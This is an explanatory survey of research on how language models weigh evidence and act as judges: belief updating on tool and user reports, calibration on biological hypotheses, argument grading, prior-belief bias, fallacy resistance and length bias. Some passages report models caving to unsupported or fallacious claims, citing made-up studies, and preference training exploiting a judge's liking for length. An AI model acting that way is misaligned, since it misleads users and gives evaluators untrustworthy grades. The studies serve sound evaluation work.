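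### How much of its own view does a model keep?

How far a report should move a reader also depends on what the reader already believes. Suppose a model works out that 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, and a calculator reports 137. The model has to combine the report with its own probabilities for the two answers. Kawada and Kellis propose that models do this according to

log-odds after the report = prior weight × log-odds before + evidence from the report

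Both log-odds compare the reported answer with an alternative. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1 on the prior, so that it counts once and in full. A weight below 1 means that the model discards part of the prior when it receives the report.

For a Bayesian reader, the evidence from the report is

log(r/(1−r)) − log ν

where r is the probability that the source is right and ν is the probability that, when it is wrong, it gives this particular answer. If a source is right 90% of the time and its errors fall evenly on 100 wrong numbers, the evidence is log 9 + log 100, or 6.8. This is a lot for a source that is wrong one time in ten, because a wrong source would seldom land on exactly this number.

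The next table applies the formula to two reports from such a source, one giving an answer the model had rated fairly plausible and the other an answer it had rated almost impossible.

| Odds of the reported answer beforehand | Probability afterwards, prior weight 1 | Probability afterwards, prior weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 98% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 8% | 96% |

The reader with a prior weight of 1 accepts the plausible report and rejects the other, while the reader with a weight of 0.4 accepts both.

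Kawada and Kellis showed a model different wrong answers to the same arithmetic problem and measured the prior weight, which is the fraction of the initial difference in log-odds between those answers that remained afterwards. In nine models, the prior weight ranged from 0.20 in Qwen3-4B to about 0.65 in Llama-3.3-70B. It was lower when the answer came from a tool than when it came from a user. Gemma-4-E4B kept 60% of its initial log-odds after a user's message and none after a tool's. In other domains, including word problems and physics, the weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.69.

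A weight below 1 is clearly a mistake only if the model's initial probabilities are reliable enough to count in full, and often they aren't. In most of the problems where a model had a characteristic wrong answer, it initially gave that answer more probability than the correct one. A model that is overconfident in its mistakes might do better by discounting its initial probabilities. Even a wrong report can help such a model. On problems that models could almost never solve alone, a report of a wrong answer close to the right one raised their success rate from 0.4% to 16%, but on problems they usually solved, a similar report lowered it from 76% to 22%.

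The models also relied on claims about the source that nobody could check. All nine were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when a user wrote "my calculator showed it" than when the user introduced the same number with "I believe the answer is". The typical difference was 18 percentage points. A real calculator result would justify a difference, but a user can claim to have used a calculator without having done so.

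Models still give some weight to their initial beliefs, so they are especially likely to accept a source's error when they tend to make the same error themselves. Gemma-4-31B accepted 65% of reports that repeated its own most common mistake, but 6% of reports that gave other numbers about as far from the truth. A second opinion from a similar model may therefore be least useful when the first model is wrong.

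### Do two messages count twice?

If two sources are independent, the shifts in log-odds they cause should add. Kawada and Kellis gave the nine models two messages, such as a tool's report followed by a user's, and compared the combined shift with the sum of the shifts each message caused alone. The combined shift fell short of the sum by 39% to 71% of the first message's effect.

The formula explains this more simply than a discount for the possibility that the user copied the tool's answer. If every message makes the model drop part of its earlier belief, the second message erases part of the first one's effect. The data support this explanation, because the second message's effect depended strongly on the model's log-odds after the first message and hardly at all on its original log-odds. Later messages also tended to count more than earlier ones, which should not happen if a reader is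 simply adding up evidence.

Identical messages had much less effect than the formula predicts. After eight copies of one tool report of a wrong answer, the total shift was between 18% smaller and 27% larger than after one copy, depending on the model. In relative terms, that looks close to the correct response, which is no further change. But the largest increase, in Gemma-4-E4B, was 6 units of log-odds, as much as new evidence with a Bayes factor of about 400 should add. It made little practical difference only because the first report had already moved the model by 23 units.

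### Is each update the right size?

Real scientific results seldom come with a known Bayes factor, but researchers can check whether the predictions that follow from them come true. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built on this idea, called EDB-Bio. It contains about 96,000 biological hypotheses, half of them true. One example is that a given drug lowers the activity of a given gene in one type of cancer cell. Other hypotheses concern which genes cancer cells need to grow, or which genetic variants influence a trait. An experiment or study that the model never sees has already settled each one.

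The model first gives a probability for the hypothesis alone. It then receives up to 16 related results, one at a time, and gives a new probability after each. Biologists ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance. For the drug hypotheses, they ranked results for the same drug in another type of cell highest, followed by results for a drug with the same mechanism, results for a different drug in the same cells, a summary of the drug's effects across all genes, and an unrelated experiment.

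Igoe and colleagues measure each update in decibans, a unit of weight of evidence. Ten decibans is a Bayes factor of 10, and 20 is a factor of 100. They sort a model's updates into five groups by size and direction, then calculate the odds that the hypotheses in each group turned out to be true. They compare these odds with those for hypotheses that started at a similar probability but had updates close to zero. If updates are the right size, hypotheses that moved up by 10 decibans should have ten times the odds of those that barely moved.

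The slope β is the number of decibans of change in the odds that the outcomes support for each deciban by which a model updates. A β of 1 means that updates are the right size on average, and a lower value means that the model overreacts. The last column shows, for a model that raises its probability from 50% to 91% (a shift of 10 decibans), where it should have stopped given its slope.

| Model | β | Probability the outcomes justify |
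|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | 0.13 | 57% |
| Qwen3-30B trained as a classifier | 0.41 | 72% |
| Qwen3-30B trained to state probabilities, without reasoning | 0.89 | 89% |

Every model had a β below 1, with values between 0.13 and 0.89 for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only the trained model with a β of 0.89 had a result statistically compatible with 1. That model left its probability unchanged after 68% of the results, and the calculation excludes those cases.

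Randomness makes the overreaction look worse than it is, because if a model's stated probability varies from one run to the next, some of its apparent updates are noise. This can't explain the whole effect, since the classifier has no such randomness and its updates were still more than twice as large as they should have been.

### Direction, relevance and order

On average, the models' probabilities moved in the right direction, rising after supporting results, falling after opposing ones and changing little after inconclusive ones. Every model gave the correct conclusion more probability after 16 results than after none, although the gains of Opus and Sol were not clearly above zero for the hypotheses about cancer growth.

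Over 16 results, the untrained Qwen3 without reasoning moved furthest towards the truth, by 4.4 decibans on average, but its probabilities were the least accurate. Opus moved only 1.4 decibans, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 58%. A model can overreact to single results and still move little overall if many of its updates cancel out.

The relevance of the evidence affected the models' updates less than it should have. Igoe and colleagues correlated the size of each update with the biologists' ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement. The best trained model reached only 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the domain. Opus gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effects across all genes, which are only indirect evidence about any one gene. All the models gave too little weight to evidence about drugs that work the same way as the one in question. In the genetic studies, they relied too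 heavily on the same variant's effects on other traits. However, where all the models disagree with the biologists in the same way, the biologists' ranking may be wrong.

The researchers tested for order effects by placing one convincing result first, fourth, seventh or last among ten. Putting it first raised the classifier's answer by 1 deciban compared with the later positions, enough to turn 50% into 56%. The effect was smaller in other models and slightly reversed in Opus, while Sol showed no clear effect.

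Conflicting evidence caused larger problems for some models. The researchers copied a supporting result and reversed its effect to make an opposing one. If the two results are independent, the shift from both together should equal the sum of the shifts from each alone. Qwen3 without reasoning missed that sum by 7.5 decibans on average, Opus by 1.6 and Sol by 0.3. A departure from the sum is not always an error, because two contradictory results may suggest that the effect varies between cells.

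### Training models on what turned out to be true

Opus and Sol scored poorly overall. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. The last column shows how often a model gives a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Ranks the true hypothesis higher |
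|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.250 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | 0.334 | 66% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 0.297 | 70% |
| Trained Qwen3-30B without reasoning | 0.193 | 77% |
| Trained Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 0.207 | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B trained as a classifier | 0.177 | 82% |

Sol and Opus ranked hypotheses reasonably well but did worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, mainly because their probabilities tended to be too low. The test was partly responsible, because only about one measurement in ten in the source data shows a significant drug effect or a gene that the cells depend on, and the standard prompt did not include an instruction to start from 50%. Adding that instruction modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse. The slope β largely avoids this problem because it compares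 updates that begin from similar probabilities.

The training method rewards a model for stating the probability that the evidence supports. After each answer, the model receives a reward of

1 − (p − θ)²

where p is its stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if it was false. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 70%. Saying 70% costs 0.21 on average, while saying 90% costs 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper, because the honest probability always has the best expected score. Igoe and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-30B with this reward, one with reasoning and one without. The classifier learned from another strictly proper rule, based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome.

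All three trained versions beat the 50% forecaster in every domain, and reasoning gave no advantage after training. The classifier had the best Brier score but a β of only 0.41, so good forecasts overall don't guarantee that each update is the right size. For the drug hypotheses, a conventional statistical model given only the numbers, without the names of genes, drugs or cells, achieved about two thirds of the classifier's improvement over the 50% forecaster, so part of that improvement required no knowledge of biology.

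Better probabilities can also help in choosing which evidence to collect. When the researchers asked models directly which of 16 experiments would be most informative, the best model's first choice reduced uncertainty by 0.062 bits, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. A program that used the trained classifier to calculate each experiment's expected benefit reduced it by 0.155 bits. This comparison favours the program, however, because the same classifier also measured the reductions.

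The training carried over only partly to new kinds of evidence. When Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two domains and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Even the better calibration may come largely from learning that half the hypotheses are true, as they were in all three domains.

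## Can models grade an argument on its merits?

A developer may want a model judge to rate how good an argument is, whether or not the model's own answer matches the conclusion, just as a teacher can give high marks to an essay she disagrees with. Researchers usually test this by comparing the model's grades with people's.

### How researchers score argument quality

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) used a public collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. Crowd workers had compared 13,952 pairs, choosing the better argument or declaring a tie on each of three dimensions. Logical quality is whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Rhetorical quality is whether the argument can persuade its audience, for example through clarity or emotional appeal. Dialectical quality is whether it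 helps to resolve the disagreement, for example by answering objections. Only logical quality is close to argument strength, and it was measured only by which argument people preferred.

People find it easier to compare two arguments than to place one on a scale, but comparisons produce only wins, losses and ties. The Bradley–Terry model turns these into scores. It gives each argument i a positive number γᵢ and assumes that

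P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Researchers then look for the values of γ that make the observed choices most probable. The odds that i beats j are γᵢ/γⱼ, so the log-odds are the difference between two scores, log γᵢ − log γⱼ. If A beats B with odds of 3 and B beats C with odds of 2, the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 6, or 86% of the time. Researchers can therefore rank arguments that nobody has compared directly, as long as quality can be measured on a single scale.

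### Agreement with human graders

Ocampo and colleagues had 12 open-weight models with 7 to 104 billion parameters judge the same pairs, then compared the models' choices and rankings with the human ones. The table shows the best model alongside two baselines that don't assess the arguments' merits.

| Judge | Same choice as the crowd worker | Rank correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
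| Random choice | 36% | −0.01 |
| Always "A" | 47% | 0.12 |
| Llama-70B, shown three examples per topic | 53% | 0.48 |

The best model matched the workers only 6 points more often than a judge that always answers "A", though it ranked the arguments much better. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 and describes this as moderate agreement. Kappa normally corrects for chance, so random guessing should score about zero, but here random guessing scored 0.286. The 0.493 therefore shows less agreement than it normally would. Llama-70B did about equally well on all three dimensions, so it wasn't just responding to good rhetoric. Only one worker judged each pair, so we can't tell how high the agreement could have been.

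A larger test suggests that much of the disagreement between models and human raters comes from pairs of arguments that are close in quality. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested two versions of Google's Gemma-4 on 15,000 pairs of arguments whose quality scores came from many human ratings. Each model judged every pair in both orders. When a model picked the same argument both times, it chose the one humans had scored higher in 78.5% of cases for the 4B version and 80.4% for the 31B version. Accuracy was near chance (55% and 57%) when the human scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at least 93% for both models when they differed by more than 0.75.

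These figures leave out pairs where a model rated the arguments as tied or changed its choice when their order changed. That excluded 33.5% of pairs for the smaller model and 10.7% for the larger one. Across all pairs, the smaller model consistently picked the human favourite about 52% of the time, and the larger one about 72%. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) also reports 72% agreement between a model judge and the majority of human participants, on 50 pairs of arguments about one topic.

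Adding more model judges may not help much. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), an entry in a contest for systems that look up material for debates, found that leading models often agreed strongly when judging debates, partly because some came from the same family. Accuracy estimates based on that agreement did not reliably match the official scores.

### Longer speeches and harsher marks

Whole speeches are harder to grade than single arguments, because a judge must weigh the reasons along with the structure and delivery. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches of about 600 words each. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automatic systems, from the early language model GPT-2 to IBM's Project Debater, produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how well it worked as an opening speech for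 its side, and the models were asked to do the same.

To compare the models with people, researchers replaced one member of a pair of human raters with a model and measured how well the model agreed with the other rater. Some models, including Qwen2.5-72B, agreed with a human rater more than human raters agreed with each other. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly, and so did OpenAI's o3, one of the most advanced models in the test. Most of the larger models did slightly better when asked for a written justification.

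Stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower marks, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as the human raters did, but it gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. A developer could use such a judge to find the better of two speeches, but its scores would be misleading about how much better that speech was. The human scores are averaged over many raters, which smooths out extreme views, so a single person might also look harsh by comparison.

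Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches. All five judges, which were models of different families or sizes, rated these above the human experts' speeches. GPT-4.1 may well have argued better, but no people rated its speeches. The judges may also have rewarded presentation, since the experts' speeches were transcripts of spoken recordings, while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary.

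### Does a rebuttal lower the grade?

How well an argument stands up in a debate also depends on the replies to it. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) compared models' rankings of arguments with those of QuAD, a formal scheme that scores each argument by which others attack or support it. Every argument starts at 0.5. An attacker with score a multiplies the argument's score by 1 − a, and a supporter with score s closes a fraction s of the gap to 1. An argument with both gets the average of the two results. One unanswered attack therefore lowers an argument to 0.25. If a third argument attacks the attacker, the attacker falls to 0.25 and the original argument recovers to 0.375.

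GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B ranked the arguments in 19 online debates and three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. They read each debate or act as a plain list of arguments and had to infer which arguments attacked or supported which. When the prompt only told them to rank the arguments, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.11 with QuAD's on both the debates and the play. Adding three worked examples that traced the attacks and supports raised the correlation to 0.46 on the debates and 0.35 on the play, where the models did best on the shortest act.

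Sanayei and colleagues also split the arguments in the online debates into quarters, once by length and once by position. The table gives the correlation with QuAD in each quarter.

| Quarter | By length, instruction only | By length, worked examples | By position, instruction only | By position, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest or earliest | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
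| Third | 0.11 | 0.69 | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| Longest or latest | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

The pattern in the first column, which the paper calls a length bias, is a difference in accuracy and doesn't show that models ranked long arguments too high. The worked examples removed most of that difference, but accuracy still varied with position.

When the researchers shuffled the arguments in the online debates without changing who attacked whom, Llama 3 70B's correlation when given worked examples fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The model had evidently relied partly on the order of the conversation to infer which arguments attacked which, a sensible but unreliable clue in a real discussion.

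A model with good judgment can still score low on this test. QuAD starts every argument at 0.5, regardless of its content. Its scores also rise with volume. One unopposed supporting argument raises an argument's score to 0.75 and two raise it to 0.875, even if the second only repeats the first, so a model that discounted the repetition would lose marks.

### When the judge already agrees

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's grade can depend on whether the judge agrees with the conclusion, which is a more serious problem. Fifteen models rated how persuasive each of 27,756 arguments was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The arguments were for and against 1,263 claims, some of them matters of opinion and others misinformation or harmful.

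The simplest comparison uses single sentences with no argument. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, praising the second sentence's "reliance on evidence" although it cites none. Human raters gave both a 1. For harmful claims, the average gap between a claim and its negation was 0.78 points in Qwen3-4B, 1.57 in GPT-4o-mini and 2.51 in DeepSeek v3.2. A bare assertion that matched a model's trained beliefs could score 6 or 7 while a well-made argument for the other side scored 1 or 2.

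"Persuasive" is arguably ambiguous, since people do find true statements easier to accept. Zahraei and colleagues therefore tried four prompts, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation, and instructions to set agreement aside widened it in 35% to 43% of conditions.

Zahraei and colleagues examined the explanations that eight models gave for scoring a bare assertion 5 or higher. Despite the high score, 88% of the explanations included an acknowledgment that evidence was missing. Another 11% included vague appeals to experts or scientific consensus, and 1% included specific studies that were made up. One model described an unsupported sentence as "quite persuasive" because it was a "generally accepted truth", while noting that it lacked evidence.

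A judge that behaves this way seems to confuse how probable the conclusion is with how much support the argument adds. Suppose a reader gives one claim a probability of 99% and another 1%. A bare assertion of the first leaves it at 99%. An argument for the second with a Bayes factor of 10 raises it only to 9%. Ranking by final probability would put the bare assertion first, even though only the argument for the second claim added any support.

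### Changing the belief to change the grade

Trained beliefs are often correct, so these results alone can't show whether a judge is responding to what it believes or to some other feature of true statements. To separate the two, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, so that no claim about him would be true or false. They trained one copy of OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 documents criticising him.

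After the praise, the model's score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. After the criticism, its score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. These are the most striking cases, and the reported average shifts were about 1.0 to 1.7 points, always in the direction of the training.

This is good evidence that an acquired belief can change a grade, but the size of the effect in ordinary use is less certain. The researchers trained the model on the favourable documents 40 times and the critical ones 500 times, far more than a developer normally would. The scores before training were also erratic, with 1 for the bare claim that Anvik is smart and 7 for the claim that he is compassionate. Still, a company that trains a model on praise for its own products should not assume that the model will grade criticism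 of them fairly.

Ordinary training can also increase the effect. In Tulu-3, an open model with published versions from each training stage, the gap for misinformation was 2.44 points after training on example answers. It rose to 3.29 after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer some answers over others, and was 3.14 at the end of training.

The problem also appeared in other kinds of grading, to very different degrees. When two essays were equally well written but reached opposite conclusions about a harmful stereotype, Gemma-2-9B marked the one with the unwelcome conclusion 3.4 points lower, and Llama-3.1-8B marked it 0.24 points lower. In debates where both sides used the same speech structure, GPT-4o-mini favoured the true side by 2.05 points. Zahraei and colleagues also count a model as prejudiced when it rejects a false claim that a retrieved document supports. That is harder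 to call a mistake, because a fact-checker should sometimes disbelieve a document.

### Judging logic instead of persuasion

Validity is a cleaner test of merit than persuasiveness, because an argument is valid if and only if its conclusion follows from its premises. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) wrote 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) and asked models whether each was valid. For example, "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines" is invalid even though its conclusion is true.

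| Qwen2.5-32B, answering directly | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments judged correctly | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid arguments judged correctly | 68% | 98% |

On average, accuracy was 35 percentage points lower when validity and truth conflicted. Having the models write out their reasoning cut this gap to about 10 points, and in Qwen3-14B from 21 points to 1. In Zahraei and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, asking for reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions. In OLMo-3 7B, the true side's advantage in debates about harmful claims rose from 0.36 points to 2.86. The results probably differ because a model can check a syllogism step by step but has no such procedure for judging persuasiveness. The models' explanations also tended to return to whether the claim was true.

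Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a possible mechanism. The pattern of internal activity that separates "valid" from "invalid" resembled the one that separates "true" from "false", and adding the pattern for "true" could make a model call an invalid argument valid. The more alike the two patterns were in a model, the more that model confused validity with truth.

Prior agreement is thus a third influence on a model's judgment, besides strength and volume. If an experiment compares twenty passages for a familiar truth with two for a falsehood, researchers can't tell which of the three influenced the model. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, raise the same concern about human readers and control for the readers' political and religious ideology. To control for prior agreement in models, researchers can use invented subjects, as Schuster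 and colleagues and Metales and colleagues did, or write matched arguments for both sides. They can also measure the probability a model assigns to a claim before it reads the arguments, then compare shifts in log-odds.

### Fallacies against a known answer

A model can believe the right answer and still give it up for a bad reason. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, built a test called LoFa from 1,952 factual questions and ten types of fallacy. The model first answers a question, and the test continues only if the answer is right. The researchers then assert a false answer without support and drop the question if the model accepts it. Finally, the model faces up to three fallacious arguments for the false answer. The resistance rate is

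questions still not answered wrongly after three arguments / questions that passed both checks

Expressing uncertainty counts as resistance. The table gives this rate for six models, all now old. The last two columns each cover one fallacy, on the first set of general questions. Equivocation is using a word in two senses, and an appeal to authority offers someone's status in place of a reason.

| Model | General questions, first set | Yes-or-no questions | Equivocation | Appeal to authority |
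|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 62% | 15% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60% | 65% | 8% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 70% | 74% | 19% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 66% | 49% | 23% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 91% | 65% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 79% | 92% | 74% |

Larger Llama models resisted fallacies better on average, but all three did badly against equivocation. GPT-4 was weakest against appeals to authority. Asking it to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but slightly lowered its resistance to appeals to authority.

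The faulty logic may not explain every lost answer. The arguments also contained facts that another model invented to make the false answer plausible. A model that accepts those facts may have good reason to change its answer, even if the argument built on them is fallacious. To isolate the effect of the fallacy, the researchers would need a valid argument from the same invented facts. The three rounds also combine weak reasoning with repeated pressure, so the final rate doesn't separate the effect of an argument's strength from the effect of volume.

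### From good grades to good answers

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested whether training a model to argue well improves its moral judgment. They had Gemma-4 4B write competing arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, used the same model to pick the winners, and trained it to produce more arguments like those. The training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous moral questions, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%.

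The model's judgment did not improve after training. Given a personal conflict told from each side in turn, it sided with both narrators 44% of the time, compared with 45% before. Its accuracy in identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Of the style features the researchers tracked, the grades most favoured words such as "must" and "should". The judge still picked the human favourite about 82% of the time on pairs it resolved both before and after training, but this agreement with people about which argument is better was not enough to lead the model to better answers.

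A model that grades arguments accurately can detect differences in quality when asked, but its grades may not affect its own answers. Kawada and Kellis's models similarly rejected wrong puzzle answers and then adopted them. A model that grades poorly may still be hard to mislead. If it marks down every argument for a falsehood, it underrates the well-made ones, but the same bias toward its existing beliefs may help it keep a correct answer under pressure.

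## Do model judges favour longer answers?

Developers often compare two models by having both answer the same questions and asking a judge to pick the better answer to each. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Length bias is a preference for longer text beyond what its content justifies. A judge that usually picks the longer answer isn't necessarily biased, because longer answers often cover more of the question or explain their steps, and a good judge should reward that. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) found that answer length correlates strongly with winning on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for testing chatbots, for both human voters and model judges.

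Experimenters can test for length bias by padding one of two answers, or by estimating what the win rate would have been if the answers had been equally long. Padding can make an answer worse, so a judge that scores the padded answer lower may be judging well. Adjusting for length can also remove credit that an answer deserves for its content.

### Lists that repeat themselves

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original, so that five items became ten. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two. The judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, so they were not choosing at random.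 The test is small and the models are obsolete, but preferring the longer version is clearly an error, because making every point twice does not improve a list.

The bias affected AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard. It ranks models by how often a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo prefers their answers to those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, on 805 questions. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked several models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the models' win rates before and after a correction for length.

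| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Normal: raw | Normal: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

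A developer could raise Claude 2.1's raw score from just below GPT-4's to well above it by adding one sentence to the prompt.

### Setting the length difference to zero

The correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ · tanh(d/s) + question term

The model term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline. The question term accounts for some questions being harder for the baseline than others. In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of this difference. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each additional sentence matters less than the one before. The coefficient φ, which Dubois and colleagues fit separately for each model, measures how strongly length is associated with winning.

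If the two answers are equally long, d is zero and so is the length term. The length-controlled win rate is the average probability of winning that the other two terms predict. Suppose those two terms add up to −0.4 on one question, and the length term is 0.8 because the model wrote much more than the baseline. The log-odds of winning are then 0.4, which is a 60% chance, but without the length term they are −0.4, which is a 40% chance.

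With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the three prompts span 10 points instead of 41. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The models that lost the most places were open ones that developers had trained on preference ratings, as we would expect if that training had exploited the judge's preference for length.

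Setting the length difference to zero can remove more than length bias. A model may write longer answers to the questions it answers more accurately, and win on those questions because of its accuracy. The coefficient φ then includes part of the effect of accuracy, and the correction removes that part too. A developer could also exploit the correction deliberately by cutting answers short wherever the model does badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on large values of φ to make this less effective.

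The corrected score still depends somewhat on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the length requested. Some of the higher-scoring answers may really have been better, since the right length for many questions is a matter of opinion.

### Is it length or information?

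One objection is that there is no length bias to correct, because a judge that prefers longer answers simply prefers more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested this by assuming that the quality a judge sees in an answer depends on a sum:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers the qualities that make an answer acceptable regardless of its length, such as correctness, consistency and inoffensiveness. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with its length. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer could not have been predicted from the question.

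The first experiment varied desirability while keeping information mass about the same. GPT-4 judged its own normal answers against the same answers pasted three times over, and against answers it had written to be illogical, contradictory, biased, offensive or full of loosely related detail. All of these lost to the normal answers more often than they won. Answers written to be logical or relevant won more often than they lost. In the second experiment, GPT-4 wrote concise and detailed answers without any instruction that affected desirability. Normal answers lost to the detailed ones and beat the concise ones.

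A judge that rewards length itself should have favoured the tripled answers. But an answer pasted three times also looks broken, which could hide a weaker preference for length. The reworded lists are a subtler test, which GPT-4 passed in 21 of 23 cases. The objection is therefore mostly right for GPT-4, but it fails for Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, which nearly always preferred the repetitive list.

Hu and colleagues also had people judge the answers. The table shows how often three kinds of GPT-4 answer beat GPT-4's normal answers. For the third kind, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to make its answers relevant and logical as well as detailed.

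| Answers | People | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 as judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The win rate was 51 points higher for the detailed answers than for the concise ones when people judged, and 50 points higher when GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 responded to the difference about as strongly as people did. Hu and colleagues treat the gap between the human verdicts and the length-controlled score as a fault in the score. This is a little unfair, because the score is meant to exclude the effect of length, which the human verdicts include.

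Agreement with people doesn't prove that the preference for longer answers is justified either, because length alone can sway people, as it did the less knowledgeable students in Wood and colleagues' experiment. More information is also not always better. When one AlpacaEval question asked whether a particular tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words that discussed how to analyse tweets, while people preferred a much shorter one. Conditional entropy doesn't measure whether the user wanted the extra information.

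Hu and colleagues propose correcting for length by comparing answers of similar length from the start. Their version of the leaderboard, AdapAlpaca, has five reference answers to each question, the shortest under 200 words and the longest between 800 and 1,000. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference answer in the same length range. On these matched pairs, win rates based on GPT-4's judgments were within about one point of those based on people's. Preference training raised the win rate of Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, by 8.3 points on the ordinary leaderboard and by 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, so most of the gain remained when lengths were matched.

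Matching answers by length also hides needless length. If a model writes 900 words where 50 would do, the judge compares its answer with another 900-word answer and doesn't penalise it for wasting the reader's time.

### A split between judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expansion of the other. The expansions were about 2.8 times as long but added no new facts, so the correct verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

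| Judge | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

These figures contradict the paper's summary claim that all the judges preferred concise answers. Claude's preference for shorter answers is also less certain than Llama's and Gemini Pro's preference for longer ones, because Claude's margin was six pairs out of 50, which could be chance.

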